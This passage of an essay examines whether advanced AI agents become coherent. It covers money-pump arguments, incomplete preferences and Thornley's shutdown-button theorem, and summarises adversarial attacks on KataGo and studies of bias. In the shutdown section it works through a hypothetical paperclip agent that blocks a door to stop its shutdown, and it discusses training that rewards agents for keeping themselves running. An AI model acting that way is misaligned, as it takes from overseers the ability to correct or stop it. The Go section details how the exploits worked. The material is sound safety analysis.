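Bales rejects all three. He thinks exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate continuity, the axiom that rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. An AI might consider one outcome so terrible that it won't accept any risk of it, however small, for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.001% risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because each penny reduces the risk. An AI that promotes wellbeing might reason this way about the suffering of infinitely many people.

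Someone might try to exploit this AI by threatening to bring about the terrible outcome unless it paid £100. Bales replies that paying probably wouldn't be the best use of £100 for preventing that outcome, given that the person might be lying. He disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but leaves that argument for another occasion.

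Yudkowsky's argument from optimisation is the main support for the avoidance premise. Bales accepts that optimisation would make an AI less exploitable than it would otherwise have been, but doubts that it would remove every weakness. He points to company boards, which face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose that three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
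|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a three-person company board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular. Companies keep majority voting anyway, presumably because this seldom does them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Yudkowsky could answer that he himself uses companies as an example of something powerful but inefficient, and that an AI might change its own program more easily than a board changes how it votes.

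Bales's more general argument weighs the benefits of coherence against its drawbacks. An agent gains nothing by protecting itself against a purely hypothetical money pump. For a pump to be a real danger, somebody must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the things it would trade for. Even then, coherence protects against only some kinds of exploitation. Someone who satisfies every axiom is just as vulnerable to fraudsters who give false information, employers and armies that use threats, and skilled investors who profit from knowing more than the people they trade with.

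Effort spent making an AI's preferences coherent could instead go into teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. Deciding exactly as the theory requires takes too much computation if the agent represents the world in fine detail. A more intelligent agent also tends to draw more distinctions, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He finds a weaker claim more plausible: optimisation will push an AI towards coherence, most strongly in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. These would include many of its dealings with people.

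This weaker claim is closer to Yudkowsky's view than it may appear, because he doesn't expect perfect coherence either, only an absence of errors that people could predict. But Bales gives a reason to expect errors to remain in rare situations where little is at stake, and people may be able to identify some of those situations.

Bales argues that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These could all be good trades, even though they look like a money pump, if the agent values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. To predict anything, people need to know something about what an AI is likely to value, and the axioms don't specify that.

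### A force, of unknown strength

The same objection threatens the argument about repair. If any behaviour is coherent by some standard, it is hard to see what an agent would need to fix. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies by distinguishing what an agent does from what goes on inside it. She imagines a creature twitching on the ground, which an observer can describe as wanting exactly that series of twitches. But if the creature in fact has other preferences, and they conflict, it has a reason to change them, and it will then behave differently.

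She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off once they settle their argument.

Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. If the program values agreeing to things, it did well. But if it aims for its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to settle on one set of weights.

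Grace describes three ways such a reason can take effect. The agent may change itself, the people or processes that produce it may change it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects a changed agent to resemble the original, but with less internal conflict. If it would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Because it no longer works against itself, it will usually pursue its goals more forcefully. Similarly, a company that changes its chief executive and strategy every few weeks achieves less than one that sticks to any one of those strategies.

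By Thornley's argument, the ball buyer might have another way to avoid losses. Its range of acceptable prices resembles a gap in its preferences. It would lose five blue balls if it bought a red ball for fifteen and sold it for ten, but it could prevent that by remembering what it had paid, without settling on a price of twelve. The force Grace describes works against waste, and an agent can sometimes stop wasting things without changing its preferences.

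Grace also allows for agents that are under no internal pressure to change. An agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and ten on other days is odd but consistent, like Chappell's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays. Its owner might still want to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better.

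She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between Allais's lotteries. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because people can't rewrite their brains and an AI might be able to rewrite its own program.

### When an agent would repair itself

In 2008 Omohundro argued that almost any AI system would try to improve itself. A change to its own program affects everything it does afterwards, so even a change that takes a lot of effort can bring benefits that far outweigh that effort. He also expected such a system to make its own goals explicit.

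Bostrom includes improving one's own thinking among his convergent intermediate goals, but he expects an agent to go less far with it if no bookmaker can exploit its inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at 60 cents collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the agent loses 20 cents. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker avoids this loss, and Bostrom adds that inconsistent beliefs may even help it make a good impression on others.

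Omohundro and Bostrom are easier to reconcile if we compare the cost of repairing an agent's faults with the losses those faults cause. Suppose a thorough revision of the agent's preferences costs $5,000 in computing time. If the agent wastes $150 a week on circular taxi rides, the revision pays for itself in 34 weeks. If its inconsistent beliefs cost it a cent a year, the revision would take half a million years to pay for itself. A superintelligence would therefore probably repair the faults that cost it most, provided it could recognise them, and leave many small ones alone.

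Recognising them is harder, because an agent has to judge every proposed repair by its present standards. Bales describes this problem for an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To break the circle, it has to give up one of the three preferences. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A. The present agent prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. It might still accept the repair because going round in circles would cost it more, but no version of the repair looks entirely good to it.

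Newcomb's problem is a clearer example of an incomplete repair. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

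Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge each act by what the act would cause. When the agent chooses, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. So the agent takes both. People who take both boxes get an average of

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000,

while people who take only the opaque box get an average of

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

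Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Many defenders of causal decision theory say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Suppose they are wrong and taking one box is rational. Would an agent that follows causal decision theory find and correct its error?

Suppose the agent learns on Monday that it will play the game twice on Friday. For one game, the predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday. If the agent changes itself now so that it will leave the $1,000 behind in that game, the change will cause the predictor to expect this and fill the box. By the agent's own causal standard, the change is worth $979,000 on average, so the agent makes it. For the other game, the predictor examined the agent on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can alter what the predictor saw, so the agent doesn't make the same change for that game, because it would only cost $1,000.

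The agent ends up taking one box if the examination came after Monday morning, and both if it came before. If taking one box is rational, the agent has corrected its mistake only for the later examinations. It has no motive to correct the rest, because it looks for mistakes using the same standard that produced them. In this respect it resembles the AIXI that never tests its dogma. Its preferences are also perfectly coherent, so a money pump wouldn't reveal the problem. Anyone who knew when it had changed itself could predict which games it would play badly.

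This counts against the idea that an agent able to rewrite itself will end up fully rational however it starts out. It does little to weaken Yudkowsky's narrower claim about avoidable losses, since the agent does remove every loss it recognises. But a fault in how an agent counts losses can hide some of them from it.

### Two friends and a pizza

Thornley's policy prevents sure losses, but an agent with gaps in its preferences might still gain by closing them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it would. Wentworth had taken the opposite view four years earlier but changed his mind after an argument with Soares.

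They picture an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. John and David must share a pizza, and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David accept a different pizza only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. But the committee has gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni. John refuses to switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David refuses to switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

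Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John and David sign a contract in advance. Suppose they expect to have mushroom on 40 evenings, when they can swap it for anchovy, and anchovy on 80 others, when they can swap it for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the 40 evenings. David tosses a coin on each of the 80 evenings and gives up his veto if it lands heads, so about 40 times. They eat anchovy about as often as before, but on about 40 evenings they have in effect replaced mushroom with pepperoni. Each loses 1 on the 40 or so evenings when he gives up his veto and gains 2 on the 40 or so when the other does, so each ends up about 40 better off.

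A single agent with the same gaps could make the same bargain with itself by choosing at random which preferences to add. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps will tend to complete their preferences, and that gaps are therefore an unreliable basis for making AI safe. They present the argument as a sketch and list some weaknesses. For example, John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

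Thornley's reply focuses on this last point. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows that it will be able to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it can look ahead, it can make both trades without a contract, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If it can't look ahead, it won't know that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Either way, the agent itself isn't under pressure to close the gaps in its preferences.

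A designer or a training process might still close them from outside, if it could foresee the trades and the agent couldn't. Thornley accepts this, but says that the result depends on which trades are likely. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, which is better than A. The other half, choosing A would have led to an offer of B+, which is better than B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability

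0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The designer can't reduce this by making the agent always choose A or always choose B, unless one offer is more common than the other. Even then, a fixed preference helps only a little. Making the agent look ahead helps more.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's side with proofs about a refined version of his policy. Under the refined rule, an agent looks at the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. The proofs show that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as judged by its own preferences. They also cover agents that are uncertain about what will happen, but not every agent that discovers options it had never thought of.

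So Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems right about short-sighted agents controlled by a far-sighted designer, which describes a good deal of present-day machine learning. It gives much less reason to think that a superintelligence would close its own gaps, because it would presumably look ahead.

### Whether conflicting values are an advantage

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the bolder claim that an intelligent agent is better off with many values that partly conflict. Hungry people who want to lose weight eat without restraint, and remember their goal when they are less hungry. An animal may ignore its fear until a twig cracks, then abandon its plan and run. Because each value limits the others, the animal seldom does anything extreme and can change course quickly when circumstances change. The paper concludes that this pluralism is "not an imperfection that an AI superintelligence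 would eliminate".

The paper also argues that an agent with a single overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to account for hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, then the remedies for each, and then how those remedies affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but introduces rust. An agent with many separate values could ignore most of this and attend to whatever matters at the moment.

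However, an agent can have many values and still be coherent. A utility function can give weight to food, health, safety and friendship. The hungry person can consistently value a meal more when he is hungry, just as someone can consistently want an umbrella only when it rains. An agent with a single goal also doesn't have to examine every possibility. A chess program aims only to win, and it uses rough rules about material and the safety of the king to choose which moves to examine.

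The argument is more persuasive when it appeals to the effort of working out in advance how much every value matters in every situation. This would be an enormous task, and an agent might do better to settle conflicts as they arise. It would then sometimes settle similar conflicts differently, and it would have little reason to prevent this where the losses were small. Plural values are therefore a plausible source of minor inconsistencies in a superintelligence, but this is no reason to think that the agent would tolerate a conflict that kept causing it large losses.

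### Leaving a gap on purpose

Thornley is interested in gaps partly because he wants to design agents that let people shut them down, and he thinks this is hard to do if the agents have complete preferences.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, which is behind this worry. The theorem concerns an agent with a button that shuts it down when pressed. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it looks ahead, and that it cares only about the results of its action and not about whether it has interfered with the button. He then proves that the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if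 it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It will make 100 by Friday if it keeps running and 10 if somebody shuts it down today. The chance of a shutdown is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it blocks the door. Doing nothing yields 55 paperclips on average and blocking the door yields 91, so the agent blocks the door.

A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent, for instance by giving it a bonus worth 90 paperclips for being shut down, but a small change to either option would end that indifference. If the price of steel fell and the agent could make 101 paperclips by Friday, it would want to stay on again. If its machine broke and it could make only 99, it would want someone to press the button. With a gap, the agent would still have no preference after a small improvement to either option.

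So Thornley proposes that agents should have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers 100 paperclips by Friday to 99, and 10 paperclips today to 9, but has no preference between 100 by Friday and 10 today. Suppose blocking the door uses up enough steel for one paperclip. An agent that blocks it will make 99 paperclips instead of 100 if it keeps running, and 9 instead of 10 if it doesn't. Thornley adds a rule that the agent should reject an option that is worse for every length of time it might run. Blocking the door is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the door alone and still makes paperclips as well as it can.

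*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a related requirement differently. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. Each act comes with an instruction to shut down or stay on. Preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else must be independent of each other.

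Thorstad doubts that designers need to go this far. His dog will drop something disgusting when he asks it to, although it would otherwise have eaten it. An agent might likewise want to continue its work unless someone asks it to stop. Or it might dislike interfering with the button, although Thornley's assumptions rule out such a dislike. Such an agent could have complete preferences, with a utility function that subtracts a large amount for blocking doors. Thorstad also objects that the proposed technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents perform worse. Thornley's proposal might have this effect. If a breakdown counts as being shut down, an agent with no preference between a long run and a short one has little reason to maintain itself.

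Even if designers did create such a gap, it might not last, because the policy that protects an agent with gaps can make them disappear in practice. Once the man has traded the egg and $100 for the album, he must refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. From then on he acts as if he preferred the album to the egg, although he doesn't. An agent that made enough such choices might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete.

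*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that the pressure to avoid losses can close only some of the gaps in an agent's preferences, and only if the agent discovers new options as it goes along. For example, an agent might be able to compare any two books and any two paintings but never a book with a painting. However many unexpected options it discovers, it will always be free to choose either of at least two, such as the best book and the best painting.

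A reader of the post objected that this protects the wrong thing. An agent with the rule chooses one of several acceptable plans and then sticks to it. If its plan is to keep running, it might do whatever the plan requires to stop people pressing the button. It would be little comfort that the agent could equally well have chosen a plan to be shut down. The author compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water and picks one at random. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can see which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one all along.

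The answer is a fair account of the mule's preferences, but people who want to switch off a machine care about what it does once it starts acting. They would need both the gap and Thornley's additional rule against interfering at a loss to itself. Even that rule wouldn't stop an agent from interfering when it lost nothing by doing so.

Training could also close the gap for reasons unrelated to money pumps. Suppose developers reward an agent for each paperclip it makes. A run that lasts until Friday earns ten times as much reward as one that stops today, so training would favour versions of the agent that kept themselves running. To preserve the gap, developers would have to avoid rewarding long runs more than short ones in every round of training, including any that the agent carried out on its successors.

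## Do errors disappear as ability grows? Evidence from people and Go programs

Psychologists have found that more intelligent people are less prone to some biases but not to others, which suggests that greater ability does not remove every kind of error. Go programs are further evidence of this, because they play better than any human but still lose to a plan that an amateur can learn.

### Biases that ability reduces, and biases it doesn't

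In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies comparing people's scores on tests of cognitive ability with their answers to problems that tempt most people into a mistake. Many well-known biases had no correlation with ability. These included anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a bad project because of the money already spent on it), and the attraction to certainty that makes people violate the independence axiom in Allais's lotteries.

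They found the same for myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. In one experiment, American students read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence showed this bias just as much as students below it.

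Stanovich and West also looked at fifteen issues on which people's circumstances affect their opinions. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any issue.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West showed that ability did help with some other problems, such as belief bias, which makes people reject a valid argument because they disbelieve its conclusion. For example, if everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are good for their health. More able students are better at seeing that this argument is valid.

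Another was probability matching. Suppose a die has four red faces and two green ones, and you win a dollar each time you guess the colour correctly. You should always guess red, which is right two times in three. Many people guess red only two-thirds of the time and green the rest, so they are right with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 56% of the time.

Stanovich and West attribute the difference to whether people get a warning that their first response may be wrong. In the cigarette problem, people are told to assume that the premises are true, however odd they seem. Suppressing their own opinions takes mental effort, and more able people are better at it. In the car problem, students aren't told to ignore which country made the car, and each student sees only one version, so they have no reason to compare the two.

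In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich writes that several classic biases are quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. He gives correlations of about .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

These results matter for Yudkowsky's argument that a capable agent will repair itself. An agent has to notice that something might be wrong before it can correct it, and people who are able to correct an error don't always notice it.

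Most of these studies used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general, and a narrow range lowers correlations. If ability varies one and a half times as much in the whole population as among students, the standard correction raises a correlation of .20 to about .29. It leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so the narrow range can't easily explain the results for myside bias.

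### Do tests of rationality just measure intelligence?

Some psychologists reply that people do badly on tests of rationality mostly because they are less intelligent. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested this with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Atlanta area, only about half of whom had been to college. Everyone took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality.

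In one of the rationality tests, people see four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, and must choose the two cards that could show the rule is false. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. The average score on ten such problems was 0.74.

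Burgoyne and colleagues estimated what the rationality tests had in common and what the intelligence tests had in common, which removes much of the random error in any single test. The correlation between rationality and intelligence was .54, so the two shared about 29% of their variance. A model in which they were the same thing fitted the data much worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

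With a correlation of .54, a person can be much more intelligent than they are rational, or the reverse. If both qualities follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly the top 2%, has about a one in ten chance of being below average in rationality.

The figure of .54 covers only three of the four rationality tests, because results on the fourth went in the wrong direction. The fourth test asked questions like this: if 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cases but wrongly gives a positive result for 0.5% of healthy people, how likely is someone with a positive result to have cancer? Out of 20,000 people, 199 of the 200 with cancer test positive, as do 99 of the 19,800 without it, so the answer is 199/298, or about 67%. People who ignore how rare the cancer is tend to say 99.5%.

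People who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth on this one. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out because including it would have made the combined measure hard to interpret. That is understandable, but the correlation therefore covers only tests on which the same people tended to do well.

More able people do seem to be better at another part of the same calculation. In two experiments with over 900 people, Stanovich and West (1998) found in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* that people who considered how often evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false scored higher on ability tests. In the cancer problem, this rate is 0.5%, the share of healthy people who test positive.

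Other results suggest a closer link between rationality and intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues mention a longer, twenty-part test of rationality that had a correlation of .695 with a short test of cognitive ability. In *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* (2025), the psychologist Timothy Bates compared statistical models of twins' scores on tests of intelligence and rationality, and concluded that rationality is part of general ability. Dolan's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (2025) reports the suggestion that a test of irrationality may just be another way to measure low intelligence.

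Even if Bates is right, errors need not disappear as ability grows. A correlation describes how people rank relative to one another, not how many mistakes the best of them make. On the card problems, the most able people could do better than everyone else and still get most answers wrong. Bates's conclusion also doesn't explain why myside bias was as common among more able students as among less able ones.

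The human data therefore show that, within the human range, ability can grow without reducing every bias. A superintelligence would be far outside that range, and nobody knows whether the pattern would continue there.

### A plan that beats the best Go programs

Go programs already play better than any human, though Go is the only game they play. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

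KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program can also search ahead, using the network to evaluate the positions it might reach.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It began with random settings and played a huge number of games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

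Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a better plan. It places a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't detect the threat. It usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect that it is losing until one move before the capture.

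The plan also worked against the ordinary version of KataGo, without the protection against early passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but KataGo still evaluates the positions it finds with the same network, so it can reach a dangerous position in its search and rate it as winning.

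The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

A person can use the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. Other people have since used similar plans against several other leading programs.

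### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the plan was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against an updated version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

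Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for longer by then. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary.

The third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at about the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions.

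They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
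| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo was trained under this rule and still made this mistake.

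The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. More search also helped the December 2023 version. When it searched 65,536 positions, the ring attack won only 27% of games, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its experiments. But each defended program still lost often to at least one new adversary, usually through a variation on the ring that would be no harder for a human to handle than the original.

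In the discussion beneath *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the weakness persists. Rings can differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in what lies inside them, and in how many empty points each group has left, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but they come up all the time when KataGo plays itself, whereas rings are rare. KataGo doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights to rings. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, and correcting that one leaves many others.

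He gave a similar explanation for the gift. The rule about repeated positions almost never affects the best move, and the shape the adversary sets up is usually harmless. KataGo's estimates in these positions don't change when the rule changes.

A later defence combines the two kinds of network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two of their own programs against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The adversary beat the program with an ordinary network in 70% of games and the program with the combined network in 24%. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the combined network, and new adversaries had defeated all the earlier defences. As of late 2026, no published test shows a top Go program withstanding adversaries trained specifically against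 it.

A match in July 2026 shows how much stronger KataGo is than people in ordinary play. The top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he had a two-stone start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Even so, observers had thought that winning one game would be a good result for him. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and protected his territory, so he seems to have won by playing well rather than by using a trick. Shin needed a two-stone start to win this way, while Pelrine, who knew about the ring, had beaten an earlier version of the program after giving it nine stones.

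### What a defender of efficiency can answer

KataGo is clear evidence that an agent can be far better than people in a domain without being efficient in it. Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient in a domain if it makes no error there that people could systematically predict. Anyone who has read about the ring can say in advance what KataGo will overlook and how to exploit it.

Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about agents that have gone through strong and *general* optimisation. KataGo's optimisation was strong but narrow, since training rewarded it for beating copies of itself, which hardly ever built rings. Omohundro similarly argued that competition puts pressure only on the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting.

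A defender of efficiency can add that KataGo's network doesn't change in response to the games it plays, so it can lose twenty games in the same way and play the twenty-first no differently. A superintelligence that lost this way would presumably study the game and change its play. The adversary also needed a lot of practice against a fixed copy of KataGo, so an agent that kept changing would be harder to train against. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while its opponents are still learning how to beat it.

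This answer is reasonable, but KataGo relied on its developers to notice the problem. They knew exactly what was wrong by the end of 2022, yet the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to a new adversary. An agent that examined itself could find one bad ring after another without learning what they had in common. On the other hand, KataGo's developers used less than 1% of its practice games to address the problem. In the experiment with nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and a superintelligence might be able to run a much longer search.

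General intelligence might correct these errors better than more practice would. A human beginner who has never seen a ring can count the empty points around it and work out that it is in danger. KataGo has no such independent check, because its search relies on the network that makes the mistake. An agent that could reason about Go in several ways could use one to correct another. It would remain vulnerable only where all its methods shared a fault, as with the AIXI agent that never tests its dogma.

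The defender could also point out that people didn't find the ring by thinking about Go. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took a trained adversary with unlimited access to a copy of the program, and a superintelligence might not let anyone experiment on a copy of itself. But people have also used the plan against FineArt, a program whose workings are secret. A superintelligence that kept itself private could still share a weakness with a similar system that people were free to study.

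The human studies count somewhat against the idea that self-examination is enough to eliminate errors. People can reflect on their own thinking, and more able people are better at correcting a mistaken first response when something warns them. Nothing warned the students in the car experiment, and the more able ones were as biased as the rest. An AI might do better because it could search its own workings systematically, whereas people have to rely on introspection and can't retrain their own brains.

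Researchers could test the defender's answer by giving a capable general AI system the records of every known attack on KataGo and letting it redesign and retrain the program however it liked. They could then train new adversaries with, say, 5% of the computation the system had used. If those adversaries mostly failed, KataGo's weakness would look like a result of narrow training that a more general agent could correct. If they kept winning with new kinds of ring, then an agent that knew about a weakness and had the means and motive to remove it would have failed to do so. The defender would then have to explain why we should expect a superintelligence to do better with its own weaknesses, in domains much less orderly than Go.

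## Do language models become more consistent as they become more capable?

As language models become more capable, they make fewer mistakes and their stated preferences become more consistent with one another. It is less clear whether their remaining mistakes become more random or more systematic. Language models learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task people can describe in words, so they are closer than a Go program to the general intelligence Bostrom had in mind.

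Researchers have tested several kinds of consistency:

- whether a model gives the same answer each time someone asks the same question
- whether its wrong answers are wrong in the same way each time
- whether its preferences fit a single ranking
- whether it judges the same evidence alike in different contexts

A model can have one kind of consistency without the others. If it always answers "seven" when asked for five plus three, its answer never varies but is wrong.

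### Systematic and random error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a very capable AI that failed would be consistently pursuing the wrong goal or would be a "hot mess" whose actions served no goal. They did the research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

They used a standard method from statistics that splits error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Then

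error = bias² + variance,

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a man who weighs 70 kg steps on each of three bathroom scales four times. The error is the average squared distance of the readings from 70.

| Scale | Readings (kg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72, 72, 72, 72 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
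| B | 68, 72, 68, 72 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
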